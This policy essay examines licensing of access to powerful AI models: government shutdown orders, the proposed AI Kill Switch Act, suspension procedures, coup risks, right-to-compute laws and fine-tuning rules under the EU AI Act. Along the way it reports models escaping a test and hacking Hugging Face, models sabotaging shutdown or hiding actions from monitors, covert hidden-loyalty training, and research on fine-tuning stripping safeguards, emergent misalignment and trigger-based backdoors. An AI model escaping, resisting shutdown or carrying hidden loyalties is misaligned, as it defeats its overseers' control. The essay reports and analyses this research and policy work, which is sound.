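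Large customers can negotiate better terms. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage rules on the Pentagon and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Hegseth still refused to give a supplier anything like a veto over military operations. A hospital has as much reason as an army to worry that a supplier could switch off a tool it relies on, but far less bargaining power.

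However, the developer's freedom to close accounts has some advantages. The developer sees attacks first and can close an account in seconds, while someone would first have to alert a state agency and persuade it to act. If the developer had to hold a hearing before closing any account, it would close too few.

A 2019 EU regulation on app stores and online marketplaces offers a reasonable compromise. It generally required a platform to give a business 30 days' notice, with reasons, before permanently closing its account, but allowed exceptions for repeated breaches and legal duties. The business could also complain and have a wrongly closed account restored. An AI developer could adopt similar rules while keeping the right to suspend access immediately. It shouldn't have to tell a suspected attacker exactly why it suspects him. It could describe the problem to him in general terms and show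 the full evidence to a reviewer who had no part in the original decision.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in Congress that would give the government a shutdown power with more clearly defined limits. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) links it to the June order and the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. On 6 August Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the bill that year (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Like the licensing bills, it will lapse in early January if it hasn't passed by then.

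The bill would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to restrict their models and to obey emergency orders from the Homeland Security Secretary, but it wouldn't license anyone. According to Anadolu Agency, it covers models developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary could act if, for example, a model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down, hid its actions from monitoring, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct.

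An order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The Secretary might first tell the company to limit access, reduce the computing power available to the model or disable one capability, and only then to suspend the model or shut it down. The company would carry out the order itself, preserve the weights and its records, and tell affected users where possible. The penalty for disobeying could reach $20 million a day, about 15 times what a company at the $500 million threshold earns from its model in a day, so few companies would defy an order while challenging it.

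The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill whose text Ted Lieu's office published, would let the company petition the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider an order, but the company would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and every order would require a report to Congress. The company could later go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

American pilots have nearly the same timetable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can revoke a pilot's certificate immediately in an emergency. The pilot then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency, and she gets an answer within five days. The board can put the FAA's order on hold and must decide her full appeal within 60 days. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the official who had just issued the order would do the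 first review. Giving that review to somebody else would be a small change and would make it much more useful.

The bill also lets only the company that receives the order file the petition. A customer such as Legion couldn't file one, even though its interests may differ from the developer's. The bill probably wouldn't have covered the June case, in which people got around a model's safeguards and the model did not act autonomously. For a flaw like that, officials would presumably still use export controls.

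### Suspension, revocation and refusal to renew

A permanent decision should follow a slower procedure than a temporary one. If the hospital engineer's account starts probing a bank, the developer should suspend it within minutes and find out later whether she was responsible or someone had stolen her credentials. It should permanently end her approval only after she has had a chance to explain.

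An issuer needs more evidence for a suspension that would affect more people. Suppose that, if a warning is right, continued access will cause $2 million of harm a day. Suspending one organisation that gains $5,000 a day from the model is worthwhile if the chance that the warning is right exceeds 0.25 per cent. Suspending 200 such organisations costs $1 million a day, so the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. A suspicion can therefore justify pausing one account, but switching off a model that hundreds of millions of people use requires stronger evidence.

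An underrated advantage of personal licences is that an issuer who knows its holders can suspend only the one it is worried about. In June, nobody could separate Fable's foreign users from its American ones, so an order about foreigners affected all of its users.

Suspensions need a time limit, because an indefinite one amounts to revocation without a hearing. British medicine has a workable arrangement, in which the General Medical Council investigates doctors but a separate tribunal decides whether to suspend them during the investigation. The tribunal can suspend a doctor for up to 18 months, with regular reviews, and after that only a court can extend the suspension. Eighteen months is far too long for a software company that may lose its customers within weeks. But an issuer of AI licences could suspend a holder for, say, 14 days, after which an independent panel would have to confirm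 the suspension or let it lapse.

Refusing to renew a short licence is gentler than revoking one, and the issuer doesn't have to accuse anyone. It can ask each holder to show that she still qualifies. This works well for slow changes, such as a move to another job, but badly for emergencies. If a danger is discovered at a random moment in a one-year licence, the issuer will wait six months on average for the licence to expire. With one-month licences the average wait would be about two weeks, but an issuer with 10,000 holders would have to process 120,000 renewals a year. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 20 full-time staff.

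Officials can also use renewal to punish a licence holder covertly. In September 1972, as the *Washington Post* investigated the Watergate break-in, President Richard Nixon predicted on tape that the paper would have "damnable" problems renewing its television licences. Challengers, some with ties to Nixon, then contested the renewal of its Florida stations' licences. The company kept the licences after an expensive fight. Congress has since told the Federal Communications Commission to renew a broadcaster's licence if the station has served the public and has not seriously broken the rules, whether or not a rival might do better.

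An AI licence could carry the same presumption, so that the issuer would have to renew it unless the issuer could show that the holder, the model or the rules had changed. Under section 558(c), if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides. This prevents an official from ending a licence by delaying the decision.

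### How the June order measures up

| Protection | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Written notice of the facts (section 558(c)) | Lutnick's letter cited the law but not the facts |
| A chance to correct the problem first (section 558(c)) | Disputed: Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix it |
| A hearing beforehand, except in an emergency (*Bell*) | None |
| A prompt hearing afterwards | Meetings with officials, but no formal hearing |
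| Compensation for blameless holders (Reich) | None reported |
| An order in proportion to the danger (Kill Switch Act) | Limited to foreigners on paper, but total in effect |
| Review by someone other than the issuer (pilots) | A court case that ended without a ruling |
| A time limit | None: the order applied "until further notice" |

The lack of a hearing beforehand is the easiest gap to excuse. If officials really thought that Fable had become a weapon, they couldn't wait for one, and most of the protections that other licence holders have wouldn't have applied either. The lack of a quick, independent review afterwards is much harder to excuse. Under the timetable for pilots, Anthropic would have asked for a review by 14 June and had an independent answer by 19 June, twelve days before its customers got Fable back. The reviewer could have seen the Amazon report in confidence, so secrecy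 didn't rule out a review.

A narrower order might also have been possible. Anthropic's eventual fix sends blocked requests to an older model. Officials could have asked for a cruder version on the first evening, sending anything that resembled security work to the older model until the company had a proper filter. Some requests would have slipped through, since the problem was that people could get around Fable's filters, but almost everyone who used the model for other purposes could have continued.

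The government also had no published standard for how serious a flaw must be to justify a shutdown. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that all AI models, like all software, have flaws that need fixing, and asks whether the government can shut down an AI company whenever one is found. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a bypass by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easy it is to find.

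Anthropic would presumably give the June flaw a low score on that scale, but companies shouldn't have the final say on a scale used to decide when the government may shut them down. If officials had to publish their own score, even without the technical details, everyone could see whether they disagreed with the company about the facts or about how much risk to accept. Officials would also have to explain themselves if they later ignored the same score at a competitor.

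## Would selective licences spread power or concentrate it?

Selective licences can concentrate power whether or not holders may sell them. The richest buyers can collect licences that are freely sold. If licences are personal and revocable, nobody can collect them, but every holder depends on the government or company that issued the licence, which may favour its friends and punish its critics. Both dangers grow as AI models take over work that powerful people used to need others' cooperation to do.

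### Seizing power with fewer helpers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could let a few people seize a country. Today a would-be dictator needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, and they can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters wouldn't need their cooperation.

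A leader could, for instance, fill an army or civil service with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its customers, and if that model helped build later ones, it might pass on the hidden loyalty. A small group could also have sole use of a model far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

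This is a forecast, and no AI-enabled coup has happened that could test it. Its most complete version requires machines that can replace soldiers as well as programmers. Sole access to a very capable model would be dangerous before such machines exist, because plotters who could disable a government's communications might need far fewer soldiers.

Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers build models that refuse to help anyone stage a coup, let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and share strong capabilities with several independent parties. They say governments should set rules on what officials may use AI for, buy military systems from more than one supplier, and ensure that no one person can direct enough of those systems to stage a coup. Governments should also avoid merging AI development into one central project unless that is needed to reduce other risks.

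Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more favourable to a central project. He suggests that the United States and its allies could train the most advanced models together, at sites with extensive security controls. He thinks this could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than leaving the work to large companies or single states. Such a project might well reduce theft. But everyone who wanted to use the best models would depend on one licence issuer, so the project would need the protections against a coup that Davidson and his colleagues recommend.

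The coup argument is a good reason to ban free resale, because plotters could otherwise buy access through intermediaries. It is a much weaker reason to restrict licences to a few chosen holders, because the people best placed to stage such a coup are heads of state, generals and AI executives, most of whom would pass ordinary vetting. A developer that gives its strongest model to only 50 trusted organisations also creates a mild form of the exclusive access that, on this argument, makes a coup more likely.

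Counting licences also misses much of the danger of concentrated power, because power depends on computing capacity too. One licensed company with 100,000 chips can run more agents than 1,000 licensed companies with 50 chips each. The developer can run its own model without a licence from anyone.

### The right of an office and the right of a person

Suppose a government gives the head of its cyber-defence agency access to a model that can take over computer networks. If the right to use the model belongs to her office, she may use it only for the agency's work, and the right passes to her successor when she leaves. If the right belongs to her personally, only the licence's terms limit her use, and she may keep access after the government dismisses her. Her successor would start without access, so the agency might have to ask its former head for help.

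A licence for a highly dangerous model is better held by an office than by an individual. An office has duties that exist apart from the licence, and other officials can judge whether the officeholder is exceeding them. Governments that sold offices weakened this protection, because buyers had paid for their powers and could not easily lose them.

But a president who can choose the officeholder can control how the right is used. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. A president could similarly replace agency heads until he found one willing to use the model against his opponents. Granting the right to the first agency head by name wouldn't prevent this, because the president could grant her replacement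 a new right.

The most dangerous uses should therefore require a second official's approval, and the president should not be able to dismiss that official at will. A legislative committee could receive a record of each use. These checks are slow, so an agency defending a hospital network during an attack would need standing permission to act within that network.

It would be a mistake to tie all of ordinary users' rights to an office or job. If only organisations could hold approvals, each user would need permission from an employer as well as the developer. A researcher investigating her own employer would lose access to the model if she were fired. Personal approvals that people keep when they change employers spread power more widely, provided the model isn't too dangerous for individuals to hold.

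### The right to compute

When England licensed printing, a few licence holders and the body that approved them gained power over everyone who wanted to publish. An act of 1662 required approval for most books before publication and aimed to reduce the number of master printers to twenty. The Stationers' Company, the guild of printers and booksellers, helped enforce the act and benefited from it. In the 1690s the philosopher John Locke objected to both the censorship and the guild's monopoly on classical texts, and Parliament let the act lapse in 1695.

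Opponents of AI licensing see a computer as a similar tool. *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, argues that access to computing for lawful purposes extends rights people already have. On this view, citizens should be free to use a model without giving a reason, unless the government can justify stopping them.

Montana was the first state to turn this idea into law. The governor signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The act requires any government restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computing resources include hardware, software and machine learning, and restrictions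 include permits, so a state licence to run a model would have to meet this standard.

A Montana agency could license people who run models on their own computers only to protect an interest "of the highest order" that no less restrictive measure could protect. It would almost certainly fail this test for a model that drafts letters, but might pass for one that can break into hospital networks if it could explain why punishing attackers afterwards wouldn't protect patients. The Act therefore makes a licence harder to justify without ruling one out. The Mackinac Center also credits it with requiring a shutdown mechanism, but the enacted text requires only a risk-management policy, and only for critical infrastructure that AI controls.

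The Act binds only state and local government and doesn't change federal law, so it wouldn't have restrained the Commerce Department in June 2026, when Fable's users lost access. It also doesn't require private developers to serve anyone. It covers use by a computer owner's "invitees", which might include the customers of a hosted service, but it gives them no claim against the provider. It doesn't change intellectual property law either, so a developer keeps whatever legal rights it has over copies of its weights.

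New Hampshire considered a similar bill in 2026. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* urged legislators to make the state the second to pass such a law. According to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*, the bill went to interim study and did not become law. Ohio and South Carolina also had similar bills that year.

The New Hampshire text, reproduced in NH Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026), based the right on privacy as well as property and free expression. Of these, privacy may be the strongest objection to a personal licence for ordinary use. An issuer that checks each holder's identity and records their requests learns what a named person is reading, writing and worrying about. That record is a reasonable safeguard when a security engineer is attacking test systems, but when someone is asking about a divorce or an illness,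 it is an intrusion with little benefit to anyone else.

### Is a licence a prior restraint?

American courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", which stops speech before it happens instead of penalising it afterwards. In the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish it. A federal court held in 1996 that his source code, the version that programmers read and write, was speech. A divided appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants lacked adequate procedural protection. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed the rules, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

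Mark and Scher doubt that the argument extends to model weights. In their view, weights are instructions to a machine, and nobody discusses trillions of them one by one the way cryptographers might discuss Snuffle. They expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and read, and the text people produce with models. For a licence to run a model, protection of the text could matter more than the status of the weights. A state that required people to get a licence before using a chatbot to write a pamphlet would be restricting their means of expression, even if the weights were not speech.

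Their main reply is that requiring approval can be constitutional even if the First Amendment applies. They draw four conditions from cases about matters such as film censorship and parade permits: the issuer must have clear standards and decide promptly, applicants must be able to go to court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. They also argue that rules that ignore the content of speech, such as limits on when and where people may use loudspeakers, need not meet all four conditions. But in the case they cite for this, *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court still expected a permit scheme to have adequate standards and allow review in court.

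How much the government must prove also depends on whether the rule targets content. A content-neutral rule must be substantially related to an important public interest. A rule aimed at particular content must serve a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary. Safety tests are hard to classify because some examine conduct, such as whether a model will seize control of a server, while others examine text, such as whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon. Mark and Scher advise legislators to prepare for the stricter standard.

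Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme could sometimes meet it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two groups it had designated as terrorist organisations. The government didn't have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that courts may accept restrictions based on future dangers from AI, and they expect judges to find biological weapons a more persuasive example than loss of control over a model.

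If the licence covers users, the comparison with *Holder* helps the government less than its proponents suggest. The law in *Holder* applied to support for groups that the government had already named, but a licence for all users would restrict millions of people whom officials didn't suspect of anything. A narrow licence for a model with relaxed cyber safeguards would be much easier to defend, because people without one could still write, publish and do research with the ordinary version.

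The four conditions also count against current federal practice. The government has kept its framework for new models unpublished, so applicants can't read the standards they would have to meet. This scholarship therefore supports a properly drafted statute more than it supports what officials have done so far.

The First Amendment generally doesn't restrict private companies, so a developer can legally reject a researcher for criticising it unless another law or her contract forbids that. But in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing views the government dislikes. A critic who lost access after officials threatened the developer could therefore have a case, but she would need to find out about the threat.

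### What licensed trades reveal about prices and entry

Many American states license hairdressers, electricians and nurses, so economists can study the effects of licensing. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013) estimated that workers with a required government licence earned about 18 per cent more than similar workers without one. Some of that gap may reflect differences in skill that their data couldn't capture. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019) compared places on either side of state borders and estimated that licensing reduced the number of people working in an occupation by 17 to 27 per cent on average.

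Licensing rules can raise prices for customers. Kleiner and three colleagues (2016) studied state rules on how independently nurse practitioners may work, and found that stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16 per cent, with no detectable effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. But licensing can also save lives. A 2020 study by Mark Anderson and colleagues found that American laws passed between 1900 and 1940 requiring midwives to have licences reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 per cent.

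These licences are personal, and holders generally can't sell them, but the ban on sale probably explains little of the higher prices. Most states don't cap the number of electricians, so a newcomer doesn't need to buy an existing licence. Training, exams and fees keep newcomers out, and would still do so if licences could be sold but every buyer had to qualify.

The AI licences developers now grant should usually affect competition less than occupational licences do, because they control access to one tool and a security tester can still work without it. The effect grows with the tool's advantage. Suppose a tester who charges $200 an hour needs 100 hours to check a hospital's software with public models ($20,000) but 20 hours with a restricted one ($4,000). If only two firms have the restricted model, they can charge almost $20,000 and keep most of the saving. If hundreds have it, competition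 should push the price towards $4,000, saving the hospital money.

The evidence on quality is harder to apply to AI licences. Most studies look for harm to customers, who have some reason to choose carefully and can complain afterwards. AI licences are meant mainly to protect outsiders, who don't choose the user. A customer might give a careless security firm five stars without knowing that its agents had damaged someone else's network. So a finding that licences for decorators don't improve customer reviews would be weak evidence on whether AI licences prevent attacks. The midwives are a closer comparison because a mistake could be fatal, though their patients were still customers.

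Occupational licensing also shows the danger of letting businesses license their competitors. North Carolina's dental board was controlled by practising dentists. After dentists complained that other businesses were whitening teeth more cheaply, the board sent at least 47 letters telling those businesses to stop. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not automatically immune from competition law, because practising dentists controlled it and the state didn't actively supervise it. An AI developer that approves rival security firms has the same conflict of interest.

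### Who is left out?

A selective scheme excludes some people deliberately and others because applying is too expensive. If an application takes $30,000 worth of lawyers' and managers' time, a bank with 5,000 users spends $6 per user, while a firm with three users spends $10,000 per user, even though the small firm may be just as careful.

Rules that start with large developers can later apply to small ones. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects a given AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. If that continued, a capability that costs $100 million to build would cost $1 million two years later. A licence triggered by that capability would apply to firms with a hundredth of the original budget. Ball prefers to regulate the leading companies rather than particular models. That would spare small firms, but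 it could miss one with a dangerous model. Belfield accepts thresholds based on computing power and expects them to rise. Raising them works only if the older capabilities have become safe enough to leave unregulated.

Individuals are even worse off when the issuer accepts only organisations, as OpenAI generally does for Daybreak Red. A volunteer who maintains widely used software could register a company but might still lack the staff policies and professional records an issuer expects. An experienced tester between jobs has the same problem.

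Academics already play little part in building the largest models, and Belfield predicts that no academic group will be able to raise the money to train one. Academics can still run and fine-tune existing models, so a licence that was hard to get would restrict the work they can afford. Approvals tied to a person's role also fit universities poorly, because students arrive and leave every year and researchers who study how models fail have to make requests that look like misuse.

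People in other countries may be excluded for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. Under another of Belfield's proposals, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. A hospital could meet every condition for a licence and still lack the chips because its government had refused inspections. Belfield intends the restriction to encourage governments to join, and he would also require the agency to share access and benefits.

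Excluded countries still get some protection when an approved company fixes software used worldwide. A hospital in Nairobi gets the same operating system update as one in New York. But there may be nobody with access to a powerful model checking a program that only Kenyan hospitals use, and its makers may be unable to check it themselves.

### Remedies

No single remedy answers both fears, and some answer only one.

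| Remedy | Would it stop rich buyers from collecting licences? | Would it reduce dependence on the issuer? |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No | Yes |
| Several issuers | A little | Yes, if their models are comparable |
| A duty to license all who qualify | Partly, by making licences less scarce | Yes |
| A limit on each holder's rights | Yes | No |

Published criteria let an applicant see why the issuer refused her and whether it approved a competitor in the same position. They also help a small firm decide whether applying is worthwhile. Attackers can read them too, so the issuer should publish the conditions but keep secret some of its methods for detecting false documents. A public condition such as "The applicant must have written permission to test the system" is useful, but publishing "The applicant must strengthen the wider ecosystem" protects applicants very little because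 it leaves so much to judgement.

If several bodies issue licences, an applicant refused by one can try another. Ball proposes a similar system for developers, in which governments would authorise competing private bodies to certify AI companies. Certification would be voluntary, and certified companies would get protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse. He includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, in which companies pick the most lenient body. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers, because this makes it harder for hidden loyalties in one company's systems to spread through an entire army.

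Having several issuers of user licences would reduce wrongful refusals but increase wrongful approvals. Suppose each of five issuers wrongly refuses 10 per cent of honest applicants and wrongly approves 10 per cent of attackers, and their mistakes are independent. An honest applicant who tries all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being refused by all of them, while an attacker who does the same has a 41 per cent chance of being approved by at least one. The issuers could require applicants to disclose earlier refusals and the reasons for them, then make their own decisions. A shared blacklist would catch more attackers, but one issuer's mistake or grudge could then exclude someone everywhere.

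Issuers should also be able to accept one another's routine checks. Janna Johnson and Morris Kleiner (2020) found that workers in occupations with state-specific licensing exams were 36 per cent less likely to move between states than workers in other occupations. A security firm that has to prove its identity and qualifications to each new developer may similarly stay with the first one that approved it. If a second developer accepted those checks and asked only about the intended use, the firm could leave more easily, and the first developer would have less power over it.

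A duty to license everyone who qualifies would do the most to reduce favouritism. Some American states have a similar duty to issue a handgun permit to anyone who passes objective checks. The Supreme Court did not object in principle to those states' rules in 2022, when it struck down New York's requirement that people show a special need before carrying a handgun in public. An AI issuer under such a duty could still reject someone with a record of hacking, but it couldn't reject a qualified firm because it preferred another. The duty would also give people less reason to buy licences.

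Legislators would have to impose this duty on private developers, who can otherwise choose most of their customers. It would also work badly for the most dangerous models, because an objective checklist can't show what someone intends to do. For those models, the issuer needs some discretion, and an independent appeals body should be able to overrule its decisions. If a developer lacks the computing power to serve everyone who qualifies, it could keep a waiting list, with some places reserved for academics and volunteers.

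Only a limit on holdings directly prevents accumulation. It should cover computing power as well as licences, and it must combine the holdings of companies with the same owner. A limit of 5 per cent of the licensed computing power would require at least 20 holders once all of it is in use, but one investor who owned ten of them could still control half if they were counted separately. The limit should also apply to the developer's own use, because the developer is the company most likely to have the largest share.

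Enforcing a limit on computing power could make the second fear worse, because someone has to measure how much each holder uses. Belfield describes a way to check this without seeing the content of anyone's computations. An auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared job. An auditor separate from the issuer could run these checks and report only breaches, so the issuer would not receive a detailed record of every holder's activity.

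## Does fine-tuning need a licence of its own?

Unlike a licence to run a model, a licence to fine-tune lets the holder turn a model the developer has tested into one that nobody has tested. The new model may behave quite differently from the one the issuer approved. An auditor who measures only computing power could easily miss the fine-tuning, because a small job may need just a few chips for an afternoon.

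When a company sells a nuclear plant, the regulator checks the buyer but relies on its earlier approval of the reactor. It couldn't do so if the seller had rebuilt the reactor. Fine-tuning likewise changes the model, so a regulator couldn't rely on an earlier approval of it. If the licence holder fine-tunes a private copy, the altered weights will still run after the licence ends.

### How easily safeguards come off

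Near the end of a model's training, developers usually teach it to refuse dangerous requests, and more training can undo this by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) tested a small Llama 2 model with 330 harmful requests, and it gave fully harmful answers to fewer than 1 per cent. After they trained it on a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, it gave fully harmful answers to about 16 per cent.

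Removing a model's safeguards takes very little data. In February 2026 Mark Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft reported that training on a single, fairly mild request had weakened the safeguards of 15 models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, complied with 13 per cent of the prohibited requests in a standard test before the training and 93 per cent afterwards.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. When they then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, some of them recommending that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave none. Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class, so the deception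 seems to have mattered more than the code. In the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached 50 per cent for some models.

Harmful training data can also look harmless. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers alone, and it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Lists written by a misaligned model passed on some of its misalignment, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect appeared only when both models had the same starting point. The risk is therefore small for a hospital that trains a model on its own doctors' notes, but larger for a company that buys training data written by a stranger's variant of the model it is training.

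Some of this damage is reversible. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restored normal behaviour in a misaligned model with a few hundred good examples. Developers can also make safeguards harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about biological threats out of the training data from the start, and their models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. That method suits biology better than cybersecurity, because a model trained without material on software flaws can't help repair them.

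Fine-tuning is also better at removing refusals than at adding skill. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the company's open model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and it still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already sold. The right to fine-tune is therefore most dangerous when the original model already has a harmful ability that its safeguards keep from the public. One example is Anthropic's Fable, which is Mythos with more safeguards. Filters that run separately from the model would still work after fine-tuning on Anthropic's computers, but someone with a private copy could leave them out.

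### What people gain from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model much more useful to people its developer didn't have in mind. OpenAI reports that it fine-tuned GPT-4 with SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, to handle customers' conversations in Korean. Summaries improved by 35 per cent, the model became 33 per cent better at recognising what customers wanted, and its satisfaction score rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. These are the seller's own figures for an old model, and a current one might do as well without fine-tuning.

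Smaller organisations have used fine-tuning to address needs that a large developer might never have met. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit that works with maternity hospitals in Kenya, adapted Meta's Llama to Swahili to help answer questions from pregnant women and new mothers. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) found that fine-tuning the company's open medical model halved its errors in retrieving information from electronic health records. Hacker, a law professor, lists finance, education and industrial engineering among the other fields where people modify general-purpose models.

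The software company Tessl argues that frontier models have reduced the need for fine-tuning. That is plausible for a bank that wants its letters in a certain style, since it can put the style guide in the prompt. It is less plausible for a clinic that needs a small model to work in a rare language on its own computer. A licence could also easily deter such a clinic. If the fine-tuning costs $500 and the application costs $5,000 in staff time, the licence makes the project eleven times as expensive.

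### On the developer's computers or on a private copy

When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the developer can inspect the training examples, test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it, and withdraw it later. In 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning guide described such a test, which covered 13 categories of harm.

Inspection has limits, though. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted both the insecure code that Betley's team used to train GPT-4o and the lists of numbers that Cloud's team used. Testing the finished model should catch more, but Betley's team also made a model that misbehaved only when a request contained a particular trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have passed the model. The developer's best protection is probably keeping the weights, which lets it watch how people use the model and switch it off if the test missed something.

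All of that depends on the holder when the copy is private. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Release* that running a model locally allows unrestricted fine-tuning, keeps sensitive data in-house and guarantees access to the same version, but is hard or impossible for outsiders to monitor. Fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about 41 data-centre chips, compared with 11 to run it at its original precision. Low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small add-on, removes much of this hardware barrier. The privacy is valuable too, since a hospital may be unwilling or not allowed to upload patients' records to a developer.

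OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July, and everyone else will lose it on 6 January 2027. These cut-offs are based on past use rather than on whether a customer is fit to fine-tune a model, so a careless but active customer could keep access that a careful newcomer was denied.

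Customers can still fine-tune some of the same models elsewhere. Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for its current customers, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the company's blog that mentions hundreds of customers and trillions of tokens. Google has let business customers tune some Gemini models through its cloud service. Anthropic has been more cautious, and offered fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small and now old model, through Amazon. All these companies apply their usage policies to the altered models. They seem to guard against dangerous fine-tuning mainly by limiting which models they offer for it, more than by restricting who can do it.

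### The EU's one-third rule

In the European Union, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose AI model becomes the "provider" of the new model, with a developer's legal duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The AI Act doesn't set these conditions, so the European Commission set them in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025; text reproduced by PPC Land, 2025). The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The Commission's online guidance still gave the same rule in April 2026.

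The threshold for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 400 billion weights would reach 3 × 10²⁵ after 12.5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take the hospital group about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the threshold is 1.4 million times higher. The group would need more than 4 trillion tokens to cross it, far more text than any hospital has.

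A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a substitute threshold. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations, the substitute is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³. In the example, the substitute is only a third of the true threshold, so customers who modify the model are more likely to count as providers if the developer keeps its training compute secret.

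The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same training data takes more computing power on a large model than on a small one, and it didn't want to discourage people from modifying small models. It also reasoned that after so much extra training the original developer couldn't foresee the risks. That is convincing for large changes, but it doesn't show that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones. Betley's team needed only 6,000 examples, and Russinovich's needed one. Computing power measures how much training someone did, whereas the danger depends on what the model learned or unlearned. Endal, Vcric and colleagues, who advise companies on compliance, make the same criticism in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (2025), and add that modifiers may struggle to estimate the computing power at all.

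The broader test could still cover a small change that removed a model's safeguards, because the one-third figure is only an indication. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third figure. A company could reasonably conclude that a smaller change would not make it a provider. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

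A modifier who becomes a provider has to document the changes, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the new one is too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and manage the risks. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. These rules don't require modifiers to get permission in advance, so the EU has no fine-tuning licence.

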